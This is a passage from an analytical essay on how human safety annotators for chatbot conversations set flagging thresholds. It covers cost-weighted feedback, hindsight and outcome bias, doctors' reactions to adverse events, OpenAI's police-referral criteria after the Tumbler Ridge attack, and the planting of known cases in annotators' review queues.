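But if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors of 49 cancel and the best threshold returns to 0. The annotator should then flag anything more than 2% likely to be harmful, by the earlier rule of 1/(1 + k).

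The table shows what four thresholds would produce in 10,000 conversations, 200 of them harmful. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 49.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Labels that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag anything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 9,800 |
| Fewest errors | 34 | 16 | 98.2% | 8,100 |
| As many misses as false alarms | 80 | 120 | 97.6% | 6,000 |
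| Lowest cost | 168 | 1,555 | 84.1% | 3,100 |

Ranking annotators by the share of labels they got right would put someone who never flags anything well ahead of someone who catches 168 of the 200 harmful conversations. Feedback that only marks each label right or wrong has the same problem. Even if every message is true, annotators who learn from all of them can end up with a flagging threshold that does much more damage.

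The figure of 49 is convenient for the example, but a company would have to choose its own based on what happens after a flag. If a second person just reads the conversation, a false alarm may waste only a few minutes, so the right threshold for a second look will usually be looser than the one for a ban or a referral to the police.

### Feedback weighted by cost

The obvious remedy is to tell annotators how many points their errors lost instead of how many errors they made. An annotator using the most accurate threshold would then hear that they had lost 8,100 points when a loss of 3,100 was achievable, instead of being praised for being right 98.2% of the time.

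Misses and false alarms have to carry different weights. Singh and colleagues gave all participants a point for each correct answer, and in one of their two experiments also took away a point for each wrong one. The penalty made no significant difference to sensitivity or threshold. The theory predicts no change in the threshold, because an equal penalty for misses and false alarms leaves their relative weight the same. Singh and colleagues did not test unequal penalties.

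Even with unequal payoffs, people in laboratory tasks usually move only partway towards the most profitable threshold, perhaps because they dislike being wrong even when accepting more errors would earn them more. They do better when the feedback shows what an ideal decision-maker would have earned, including when the ideal choice turned out to be wrong.

Cost-weighted scores also depend heavily on luck when harm is rare. An annotator at the lowest-cost threshold would miss about three harmful conversations per 1,000 on average, but could easily miss one this month and five the next. With about 155 false alarms each month, their score would double from roughly 200 to 400 even though their judgement had not changed.

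A company can avoid much of this by asking for a probability and letting software apply the threshold, so that annotators don't have to balance misses against false alarms. If the policy sets the threshold at 2% and an annotator gives a conversation a 10% chance of being harmful, the software flags it. A long run of harmless outcomes then becomes useful, because people should state lower probabilities when harm is rarer. But the decision would depend on whether people can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and the calibration training described earlier did not test such fine distinctions. A scale with several steps below 10% would at least let annotators try to make them.

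Researchers have also moved thresholds by giving false feedback. Schwark and colleagues told some participants that they had missed a target after 20% of their correct "absent" answers. These participants then found more of the real targets but raised more false alarms, so Peltier and Becker interpret the result as a change in threshold, not sensitivity. False feedback is a poor choice for a company. Annotators who believed it would overestimate how common harm is, which would ruin their calibration, and those who found out it was false would have good reason to ignore later feedback. A company can instead give annotators a reason to flag more by telling them, truthfully, that misses are worse than false alarms.

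### Feedback after every item or in summaries

Giving annotators a summary might avoid repeatedly telling them that outcomes were harmless, but there is little evidence that it would keep their threshold from shifting. The meta-analysis detected no extra shift with summaries, but its six estimates all came from one publication. Caruso and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on immediate feedback. They also describe a mammogram experiment in which summaries that exaggerated the number of missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer, so a summary can shift the threshold if its content is striking enough.

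The effects of feedback after every item can also outlast the feedback. In the blood-cell experiment, some novices first worked with feedback, ending with a stretch in which 20% of cells were abnormal. They then worked without feedback on a set in which half the cells were abnormal. Their average threshold was still 0.89, compared with 0.04 for novices who had not yet received feedback, and it did not fall over 120 trials. For our annotator, that difference would reduce the hit rate from 83% to 54%. A company that gives immediate feedback during training should therefore consider how much of the training material is harmful. The same concern is one reason to plant known cases in the queue later on.

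A different advantage of summaries is that they can report the two error rates separately. "You flagged 84% of harmful conversations and 16% of harmless ones" describes the annotator's threshold regardless of how common harm is. An annotator who instead sees a count of three misses and 155 false alarms may flag less, even if the company is satisfied with both rates.

The hit rate, however, takes a long time to measure. A month with 1,000 conversations would contain about 20 harmful ones, and catching 17 of them is compatible with a true hit rate from about 62% to 97%. The false-alarm rate becomes precise much sooner because the same month contains about 980 harmless conversations. If the false-alarm rate falls from 16% to 1% within a month, the hit rate will have fallen too, unless the annotator has also become much better at recognising harm. The manager should therefore check a sample of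 the conversations the annotator passed before treating the drop as an improvement.

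## What annotators and institutions do after a confirmed harm

An annotator may hear for months that conversations were harmless, then learn that one they passed ended in an attack. Routine feedback tends to make people flag less, but a confirmed harm gives them a strong reason to flag more. There are no direct studies of safety annotators, so the best evidence comes from laboratory experiments and studies of doctors whose patients came to harm.

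The cases people remember are nearly always misses. If an annotator flags a threat and the police step in early, there is no attack to remember, and a false alarm usually stays between the company and the user. News of a miss may take months to arrive, and it brings blame, because relatives, reporters and lawyers will want to know who read the conversation and did nothing. A miss gives no information about false alarms, so an annotator who resolves to flag every similar conversation afterward doesn't know how many harmless people have written much the same thing.

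### Judging a decision by how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants estimated the probability of four possible endings. Those who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and each group rated the ending it was told as more likely than the uninformed participants did. In another experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they still overestimated its probability.

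A manager who rereads a conversation after an attack will tend to find the warning signs more obvious than they were. Asking the manager to ignore the attack will probably not prevent this.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result, even when we know everything the decision-maker knew. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. When decisions like this turned out well, students rated them as better and the people who made them as more competent. The students who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but outcomes still affected their ratings.

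A manager can avoid hindsight bias and still show outcome bias. They may accept that the chance of violence was only one in 1,000 and still consider the annotator careless because violence occurred. Outcome bias also lets careless work go unnoticed. If an annotator skims a threatening conversation and passes it, harm will rarely follow, and nobody will ask how carefully they read it.

### Why a rare harm can seem impossible until it happens

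Before the attack, the same annotator may have given the danger too little weight. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2004 how this can happen. In one of their problems, participants chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Half of them read these odds, while the others had to infer them from the results of pressing two buttons as often as they liked. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from experience.

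Most people who learned from experience stopped early, typically after about 15 presses in total. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. Participants also gave more weight to recent results than to earlier ones, so a rare loss could strongly affect their choices if it had just happened.

Serious violence is much rarer than one in ten. Suppose one in 5,000 conversations about violent fantasies is followed by an attack, and an annotator reads 1,000 of them. Even if the company reported every outcome, the annotator would have an 82% chance of never hearing of an attack. A colleague who heard of one would have a personal record of one in 1,000, five times the true rate. Most of the team would then underestimate the danger and a few would overestimate it, although they all did the same work.

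### Doctors after a bad outcome

Researchers can use hospital and insurance records to see how professionals behave before and after a patient comes to harm. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, studied Ontario doctors who treated older patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Warfarin prevents many of these strokes by reducing clotting, but it can cause serious bleeding.

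The researchers identified 530 doctors who had a patient hospitalized with bleeding while on warfarin. They compared the last patient each doctor had treated before the bleed with the first one afterwards. The share who received warfarin fell from 48.5% to 41.9% within 90 days, and to roughly 36% three to six months after the bleed. At nine to twelve months, it was still significantly lower than before. The doctors' use of another heart drug did not change, which makes it less likely that they were simply seeing different patients.

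The researchers also examined 704 doctors whose patients had a stroke while not on warfarin. This time prescribing did not change significantly, but the study could reliably detect only a fairly large increase. In the second half of the year, the estimated odds of prescribing were more than 20% higher than before the stroke, though this could have been due to chance.

Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors may regret harm from something they did more than harm from something they left undone. Nakamura suggested, in a submission to a Japanese government panel on compensation for the side effects of cancer drugs, that doctors attribute a stroke to the patient's illness rather than to their own decision. The records cannot confirm either explanation because they contain nothing about what the doctors thought.

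*The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) found a shorter reaction. The study covered 7,370 doctors and 416,720 visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients who were short of breath. Doctors tested 9.0% of these patients for a blood clot in the lungs, and their testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points in the ten days after they diagnosed one. Ly detected no significant increase in the following 50 days, but could not rule out one of the same size.

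The event that set off this change was a successful diagnosis, so it resembles a confirmed hit more than a miss. Fear of lawsuits probably doesn't explain the change, because patients cannot sue these doctors personally for malpractice.

The economist Manasvini Singh studied more than 86,000 births that took place at two hospitals over 21 years. The births involved 231 doctors, according to AAAS's *If doctors use heuristics to guide delivery decisions*. In The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, Singh explains that doctors tended to switch delivery methods after complications. They were up to 3.6% more likely to perform a caesarean on the next patient after a difficult vaginal delivery, and up to 3.4% more likely to choose a vaginal delivery after a difficult caesarean.

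*Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room* (Li and Colby, 2021) reports that doctors reacted only to the immediately preceding delivery, and only if it was within the past 72 hours. More experienced doctors switched more often, so a company should not assume that its senior annotators will be immune.

| What happened | What doctors did next | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A patient on warfarin bled | Prescribed less warfarin | At least nine months |
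| A patient not on warfarin had a stroke | No significant change | – |
| The doctor diagnosed a clot in the lungs | Tested more patients for clots | Ten days, possibly longer |
| A delivery had complications | Switched methods more often | Up to 72 hours |

### Whether the changes improved care

The fall in warfarin prescriptions probably made care worse. More than 90% of the patients, before and after the bleeds, were at high risk of stroke, and clinical trials had already shown that drugs like warfarin reduce that risk. One patient's bleed should have counted for very little against those trials. But Choudhry and colleagues did not measure how many strokes or bleeds followed the change, so the size of any harm is unknown.

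The extra tests for clots are harder to judge. They may have corrected earlier undertesting, or they may have gone to patients who did not need them. Ly could not compare the share of positive tests before and after a doctor's first clot diagnosis, because the earlier period by definition contained no diagnosed clots.

Switching delivery methods after a complicated birth seems to have hurt patients slightly. Li and Colby report small increases in deaths of mothers or babies and in outpatient visits. The Conversation's estimate of about 73 potentially inappropriate deliveries per hospital per year looks too high. The hospitals averaged roughly 2,050 births a year each, so 73 would be 3.6% of all births. An effect of at most 3.6% could produce that many only if nearly every birth followed a complicated one.

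Singh also points out that reacting to a bad outcome can be sensible. A doctor who misses a diagnosis and then orders more tests may have been ordering too few. An annotator who misses a threat may likewise have been demanding too much evidence. But the next conversation in the queue is usually unrelated to the missed one, just as successive patients in a delivery ward are unrelated. An annotator who flags it only because the attack is fresh in their mind has not learned anything about that conversation.

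These studies suggest that a confirmed case will affect annotators, but not for how long. A company could find out by comparing each annotator's hits and false alarms in the weeks before and after the news, and auditing a random sample of their work to find the misses. The comparison should continue for several months, because the fall in warfarin prescriptions was larger after three months than at first.

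It is also uncertain whether annotators would report more or fewer users after a confirmed harm. If they react as the Ontario doctors did, they may respond more to having wrongly reported a user than to having failed to prevent an attack, because the report was their own action. After Tumbler Ridge, however, the public blamed OpenAI for failing to act. People could hold the company responsible because its staff had examined the account, whereas a patient's stroke can look like bad luck.

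### What OpenAI changed after Tumbler Ridge, and when

An institution can respond to a confirmed harm by changing its rules. The new rules affect every annotator, including those not involved in the case, and last until someone changes them back. It is therefore important to know whether each change came before or after the Tumbler Ridge attack.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI reviews the account and bans it, but does not tell the police |
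| "Several months" before 26 February 2026 | OpenAI revises its criteria for referrals, by its own account |
| 10 February 2026 | The user kills eight people |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI says the revised criteria would lead to a referral, and promises further changes |
| 30 October 2026 | OpenAI discloses that it made over 200 referrals from July to September |

OpenAI's staff disagreed about the June decision. *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police.

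The employees who wanted to call the police may have had better judgement, but one case isn't enough to establish that. Someone who urged a referral in 300 other cases that came to nothing would also have been right about this one. To compare the employees fairly, OpenAI would need a record of what each recommended in all the cases they discussed.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in the letter of 26 February that the revised criteria were more flexible. They no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence. If the letter's dates are right, this revision came before the attack, so it could not have been a response to it. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not say exactly when it made the change, although reporters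 asked several times.

OpenAI's claim that it would now refer the account would mean very little if the company had written its new criteria after the attack, because it could have fitted them to this case. Criteria written beforehand provide a better test, but hindsight bias could still affect it because the people who applied them knew about the attack. A company that referred every banned account would also have referred this one, so judging the criteria requires knowing how many other accounts from 2025 would meet them. OpenAI may be able to find out, because CityNews reported in March that the company had been asked to review cases it had previously flagged.

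In response to the attack, OpenAI also promised to keep strengthening its referral criteria, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. It promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, because it had discovered after the attack that this user had opened a second account. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

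Outsiders still cannot tell whether the threshold moved again after February. When OpenAI described its criteria publicly in April, it used almost the same wording as in the letter. British Columbia sued the company in September, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it promised. In October, OpenAI went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

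It is also unclear what the police would have done with a referral from OpenAI, or whether it would have stopped the attack. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the attack could have been prevented, and he may be right. But the police had already dealt with the user over mental health concerns, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

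### More than 200 referrals and no baseline

OpenAI's figure of over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 can't show whether its criteria improved. As Rijo points out, the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country or type of threat, and it didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. The total may not have risen, and if it did, the cause may have been that OpenAI loosened its criteria, that its software found more threats, or that more people used ChatGPT.

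OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports about the Florida and Brazilian cases described earlier. In the Brazilian case, the man's lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police would find it harder to tell a plan from a fantasy that the chatbot had encouraged, and their conclusion would be less useful as feedback to whoever made the referral.

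The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said which figures the reports will contain. The reports could easily describe several plots that the police stopped and omit the people they questioned for no good reason.

Leyton-Brown warned about these wrongly flagged users. He recalled parents whom companies had reported for photographing their child in the bath, and innocent people who had great difficulty getting off no-fly lists. After an attack, politicians hear from the victims' families and have much less reason to ask about people who were wrongly flagged. Eby argued that companies cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds and proposed a national minimum. That would make companies more consistent, but the government would still have to decide how many harmless users the police should visit.

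The same trade-off applies to what the chatbot may discuss. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user appears to fixate on violence, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. OpenAI also said ChatGPT would withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers, even when their questions seem harmless. Ending a novelist's chat does far less damage than sending the police to their home, but it may happen much more often, and few of the people affected will complain publicly.

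### What one miss can justify

A single confirmed miss can show that a rule rests on a false assumption. For example, a company might refer users to the police only if they name a target, because it assumes that everyone planning an attack will name one. One attacker who never names a target would disprove this. A miss can also expose a fault in the process. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a banned user got back onto ChatGPT with a second account. OpenAI can get better at detecting returning users without referring any more people to the police.

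But one miss is weak evidence about where to set the threshold. Unless a company reports everyone, it will eventually miss an attacker, even under a good rule. Suppose a lax rule lets through one attack a year on average and a careful rule lets through one every four years. The chance of exactly one attack in a given year is 37% under the lax rule and 19% under the careful one. If the company thought its own rule was equally likely to be lax or careful, one attack that year should raise its belief that the rule is lax from 50% to only 65%.

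The rate of violence among similar users is just as uncertain. Suppose the company had banned 1,000 users for violent content without referring them, and one of them later attacked people. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. Under the threshold rule given earlier, reporting all of these users would be justified if a missed attack were at least 180 times as bad as a wrongful referral at the upper end of the interval, or about 40,000 times as bad at the lower end. Even this range overstates the case for reporting, because a company that investigates only after an attack will always find at least one.

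The company might instead decide that it had underestimated how bad a missed attack is. This could justify a lower threshold without new evidence about how common attacks are. But people already knew that mass shootings were terrible, so the company should explain why it weighed missed attacks against false alarms differently before. If it can't, it may just be reacting to blame, and could reverse itself after the first widely publicised arrest of an innocent user.

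### Following up the accounts near the threshold

The most useful data would cover people the company refers under its new criteria but would not have referred under the old ones. The figures below are invented.

| Referrals in one quarter | Number | Real threats | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would also have met the old criteria | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Met only the new criteria | 150 | 6 | 4% |
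| All referrals | 200 | 16 | 8% |

The new criteria catch six more real threats, but for each one the police also investigate 24 more people who posed no danger. The change is worthwhile only if missing a real threat is more than 24 times as bad as a wrongful referral. The overall total of 200 referrals and 16 real threats is misleading here, because it gives a ratio of only 11.5 wrongful referrals to each real threat.

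The company would need a definition of a real threat that doesn't require an attack to have happened, because a successful referral prevents one. It could count cases in which the police found a weapon and a specific plan. It should also find out what happened to the people it wrongly referred. A short conversation with an officer is a much smaller harm than 54 days in custody, so the company can't decide how much weight to give a false alarm until it knows which outcome is typical.

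Accounts that the company does not refer are harder to follow up because violence is rare among them. If one in 1,000 of these users later attacks someone, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no attackers. The company would need to check many thousands of accounts or look for more common outcomes, such as later charges for making threats. Either approach would usually require help from the police, who would then learn the names of people the company had decided not to report. An independent body could match the names against police records and return only totals, although some users could not be identified.

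The company can check, without involving the police, whether banned users return under new accounts and what they write there. If users it chose not to refer often come back with more detailed plans, that would support lowering the threshold for referral. If almost none do, the threshold may be right, but some of those users may have moved to another company's chatbot.

When the company tells annotators about a missed attack, it should include whatever it has learned about similar accounts. "One of the 4,000 users who wrote this kind of thing attacked someone" gives annotators some idea of the risk. If they hear only about the attack, they will have to guess how many users wrote similar things and didn't attack anyone.

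## Planting known cases among routine work

A company can reuse a confirmed case by adding the conversation to the queues of annotators who have never seen it. These annotators label it like any other conversation and then learn the answer at once, instead of months later or never. The company also decides how often known cases appear, so it can offset the long runs of harmless outcomes that make annotators reluctant to flag conversations. There is no known trial of the method with safety annotators. The evidence comes from airport security, crowdsourcing, laboratory search tasks and phishing emails.

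### How the method works

1. The company chooses confirmed cases, along with similar conversations that experts have found harmless, and fixes the correct label for each under the current policy.
2. It inserts them into the queue at irregular intervals. Annotators may know that the company plants cases, but not which ones.
3. It records each annotator's label and stated confidence.
4. It reveals the answer, preferably with the reason. It also removes the planted conversation from the live system, so that nobody reports a user whom the police arrested a year ago.
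5. It tracks each annotator's hits and false alarms on planted items over time.

The planted cases need to include harmless conversations because an annotator who flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Confirmed cases that the policy allowed should go to the policy's author instead of into the queue.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports already do this on a large scale. Security officers look at X-ray images of luggage all day and almost never see a real bomb. Threat image projection is software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. If the officer spots the weapon, the software immediately notifies them that it was fictitious.

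Many countries require the software, and airports also use it to assess staff. At many airports under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

It is harder to tell whether the fake weapons help officers find real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which detection improved at airports that had adopted the system, compared with those that had not. Officers also said it made the work more engaging. But the performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot check how large the benefit is today.

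### Hidden and visible gold questions

In crowdsourcing, companies plant items with known answers mainly to catch careless workers. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) lists them among the standard quality checks. Hidden gold questions test workers without teaching them anything, because the company keeps the answers to itself. If workers see the correct answer after they respond, the items are called visible gold questions.

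*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) tested visible gold on workers who drew boxes around every face in a photograph. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how closely the boxes matched the correct ones. Workers without gold questions averaged 73.7, and those who received one gold question for every four ordinary ones averaged 75.5. Putting all the gold questions at the start produced the same 75.5 average, but quality then declined as workers continued. Quality held steady when workers received gold questions throughout the task.

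An improved version raised the average to 79.3. It tested workers often at first and less often later, showed their running scores, paid bonuses for good work and blocked people who repeatedly failed.

Learning may explain only part of these gains. The workers with gold questions also received warnings that poor results could exclude them from future tasks, and many left after a few photographs. If the careless ones left first, the average would rise even if nobody improved. A company with a fixed team of annotators would not benefit from such departures.

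### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find other, rare ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the experiment. Participants searched 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, and 2% of these bags contained a weapon. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags among them, with weapons in half the bags, and gave feedback on every answer during those bursts.

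The bursts worked, in that participants were no more likely to miss a weapon among the 1,000 bags than during the bursts. But participants also raised more false alarms, and their ability to recognise weapons, measured as sensitivity (d′), stayed about the same. The bursts had lowered their threshold for reporting a weapon. Two later studies, of specialists who screen for cervical cancer and of airport screeners, found that bursts also improved sensitivity.

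### Four experiments with planted letters

Becker's team asked whether single planted targets, scattered through the work, would work as well as a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. A tenth of the ordinary displays contained a T, and students received no feedback on any ordinary display. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in one burst or scattered among the others. Both arrangements helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. The scattered displays all contained a T, so they raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%.

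The second experiment tested whether the benefit would extend to other targets. Its 160 participants looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 planted displays contained each letter. The more often they planted a letter, the more participants tended to improve at finding it. When all 50 contained the same letter, participants did not get better at finding the other one.

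The third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 people to find out why. The researchers planted one letter four times as often as the other. Overall, participants found 75.6% of the ordinary targets with planting and 68.0% without it. With planting, they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen more often. They did not inspect more shapes before giving up, and were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

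The fourth experiment, with 81 people, repeated this design but gave only about half of them feedback on the planted displays. Detection of ordinary targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4% across both groups, and the gain did not depend reliably on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common.

Feedback may have helped people find the seldom-planted letter, since detection of that letter improved only in the group that received feedback. The evidence is weak because the improvement was significant only on a one-sided test and the difference between the groups was not significant. People who received feedback also found more targets overall, 75.1% compared with 68.0%. But those averages include the part of the experiment in which nobody received feedback, so the groups may simply have differed in ability.

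### Why safety annotators would probably need the answers

Someone who spots a T in a visual search task doesn't need anyone to confirm it, but annotators may read a planted conversation without realising that it is harmful. If they pass it as safe and get no feedback, the planted conversation will not make harm seem any more common to them.

The skin-lesion study described earlier supports this. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, people judged sets of 80 images. After a set in which half the images showed cancer, they were more willing to report cancer in the next set, but only if they had received feedback on the first. Their sensitivity barely changed, and the greater willingness showed no sign of fading, even when a day or more passed between sets. Labeling safety data is more like judging skin lesions than judging letters, so I expect planted cases to do little unless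 the company reveals the answers.

The letters may also understate how many false alarms planting causes. Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader in simulated breast screening. Under the standard procedure, two people examined every image and a third settled disagreements. Under the alternative, one person examined each image, which left time for planted targets with feedback. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the planting in advance.

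When the targets were letters, people found more of them, and sensitivity may have improved slightly. With blurred discs, which looked more like tumours, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

Planting may not have caused the whole increase in false alarms. The alternative procedure kept a flag if either of two reviewers agreed with it, which made false alarms more likely to be kept. Still, many harmless conversations resemble harmful ones, as the discs resembled the background, so a company should expect some increase in false alarms and measure it.

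### Tests with text

The closest test of which known cases to plant in a labelling job comes from online shopping. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010), crowd workers judged whether search results matched what a shopper wanted. A phone case, for example, does not match a search for "iphone". Workers first had to pass a training round, then received five known-answer items for every 20 ordinary ones, with an explanation whenever they were wrong.

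About 83% of the ordinary results did not match. The researchers gave five groups different mixes of known-answer items, with the share that did not match ranging from 8% to 84%. The table compares the most balanced mix with the most realistic one. I calculated the last row from the published figures.

| Result | 47% "not matching" | 84% "not matching" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of individual workers | 74.9% | 79.0% |
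| Accuracy of the majority vote | 87.7% | 85% |
| Rarer kinds of result that the majority called "not matching" | about 30% | about 42% |

Individual workers were more accurate when the known-answer items resembled the real stream, partly because they had learned to choose the most common label. The majority vote was more accurate when the known-answer items were balanced across labels, and it missed fewer of the rarer results. For safety labels, where the rare items matter most, this is a reason to plant a higher proportion of harmful conversations than the stream contains, especially if several annotators label each conversation. But only 25 workers passed training in the balanced group and 17 in the realistic one, and Le and colleagues report no significance tests.

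Researchers have studied a similar question in phishing training. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people on emails of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing, then tested them on new emails of which 20% were. *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that more frequent phishing emails in training increased people's sensitivity and affected their readiness to call an email phishing. It also reports that detailed feedback helped more than outcomes alone. The team's 2024 study, described earlier, found a similar effect on readiness but no significant effect on sensitivity, so the effect on readiness is better established than any gain in sensitivity.

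Many employers also plant simulated phishing emails in their staff's inboxes. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers nearly three million such emails at six institutions. The median click rate was 25.1% in each institution's first five campaigns, 17.9% in the next five and 13.4% after that. The study had no control group, so staff may have become warier for other reasons. They may also have started to ignore genuine emails, which click rates on simulated ones don't measure.

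### How many cases to plant

Planting enough cases to change an annotator's threshold may take a lot of work. The earlier annotator has a d′ of 2 and a queue containing 20 harmful conversations in every 1,000. Suppose they choose the threshold that produces the fewest errors across everything they read, including planted cases. The table shows what would happen to the 1,000 real conversations.

| Harmful cases planted | Share of the queue that is harmful | Real harmful conversations flagged | Real harmless conversations flagged |
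|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3 of 20 | 2 of 980 |
| 89 | 10% | 9 of 20 | 18 of 980 |
| 307 | 25% | 13 of 20 | 59 of 980 |
| 960 | 50% | 17 of 20 | 155 of 980 |

The annotator catches more harm with each row but gets no better at recognising it. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the last row is the best of the four, but it almost doubles the annotator's workload. The company could get the same threshold with much less effort by asking annotators for probabilities and using software to flag cases.

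A smaller number of planted cases can still be useful for practice and measurement. Hettiachchi and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from research on tasks such as guessing a product's price, which is to plant about the square root of the number of ordinary items, or about 32 for 1,000 conversations. An annotator who caught 27 of 32 planted harms would have a true hit rate between about 67% and 95%. With 89 planted harms and a similar score, the range would narrow to about 75% to 91%. Any harmless conversations the company plants would add to these totals.

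### How planting distorts stated confidence

Planted cases can spoil an annotator's calibration even as they improve the hit rate. If annotators come to believe that 10% of conversations are harmful when the real figure is 2%, they will overstate the probability of harm in every real conversation. The company can correct for this if it knows both shares:

real odds = stated odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [s / (1 − s)]

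Here p is the share of real conversations that are harmful, and s is the harmful share of the whole queue, including planted cases. If p is 2% and s is 10%, a stated probability of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 16%. If the company plants enough harmful cases to raise s to 25%, the same stated probability corresponds to only 6%.

The correction assumes that annotators fully adjust to the higher share of harmful cases and that planted harms are as easy to recognise as real ones. Neither is certain, so the company should check the corrected probabilities against a random audit of real conversations. It should also tell annotators roughly how common harm is outside the planted set, though this may not be enough, since Chen and Howe's participants knew about the planting and still raised more false alarms.

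### Which harms to plant

Becker's second experiment suggests that annotators will get better at finding whatever the company plants most. If most planted cases are phishing requests, annotators may read every conversation with phishing in mind and overlook a stalker's polite question about an address. Most confirmed cases come from conversations that somebody flagged, so a company that picks from them at random will mostly plant harm that annotators already recognise, and their hit rates will be misleadingly high.

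The planted set should include more examples of the harms that audits show annotators are missing, and of those that do the most damage. The harmless examples should be chosen just as carefully, because if every planted threat is real and every planted recipe is harmless, annotators can score well by reacting to the topic alone. Including a threat from a novelist's draft would test whether they can tell a fictional threat from a real one.

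### When annotators recognise a planted case

Planted cases show how well annotators do ordinary work only if annotators can't tell the two apart. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport security officers to rate 600 images with fake weapons. The officers judged that 34% had a visible fault or showed an unrealistic scenario. The share was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. In earlier interviews, officers had described one unrealistic scenario, a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers at this airport caught 88% of fake weapons, but their hit rate for real ones could be lower if some of the fakes were recognizable as fakes.

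Annotators can also spot planted cases taken from old conversations, which may mention last year's news or contain replies in the style of a chatbot the company has since replaced. If the company removes names to protect victims, the gaps may reveal that the case is planted. Annotators will also recognise a case that made headlines. Hettiachchi and colleagues caution that crowdsourcing workers can mark visible gold questions, and that third-party plug-ins may let others detect them in advance. A small set of cases may therefore not stay secret for long.

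Rewriting a case can remove these marks, but it may also remove the detail that made the conversation dangerous, so an expert should check that the original label still applies. The company can then mix planted and real conversations and ask a few annotators to guess which are which. If they do much better than chance, the planted cases need more work. The planted cases may also be recognizable if an annotator catches 90% of planted harms but, judging by audits, only 60% of similar real ones.

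### Harms that nobody has confirmed

A company can plant examples only of harms it knows about. If users invent a new kind of fraud, annotators won't have practised on it, and those who have learned to look for familiar scams may be slow to notice it. The letter experiments support this concern, since planting one letter didn't help people find the other.

But a new fraud may share much with old ones, whereas a T and an O have almost nothing in common. In another of Wolfe's 2007 experiments, which Chen and Howe describe, people looking for any tool found a rare one more often if a different tool appeared frequently. Frequent water bottles did not help them find a rare gun. Planting varied examples of fraud might therefore help annotators recognise a new type of fraud, but probably not a new kind of violence.

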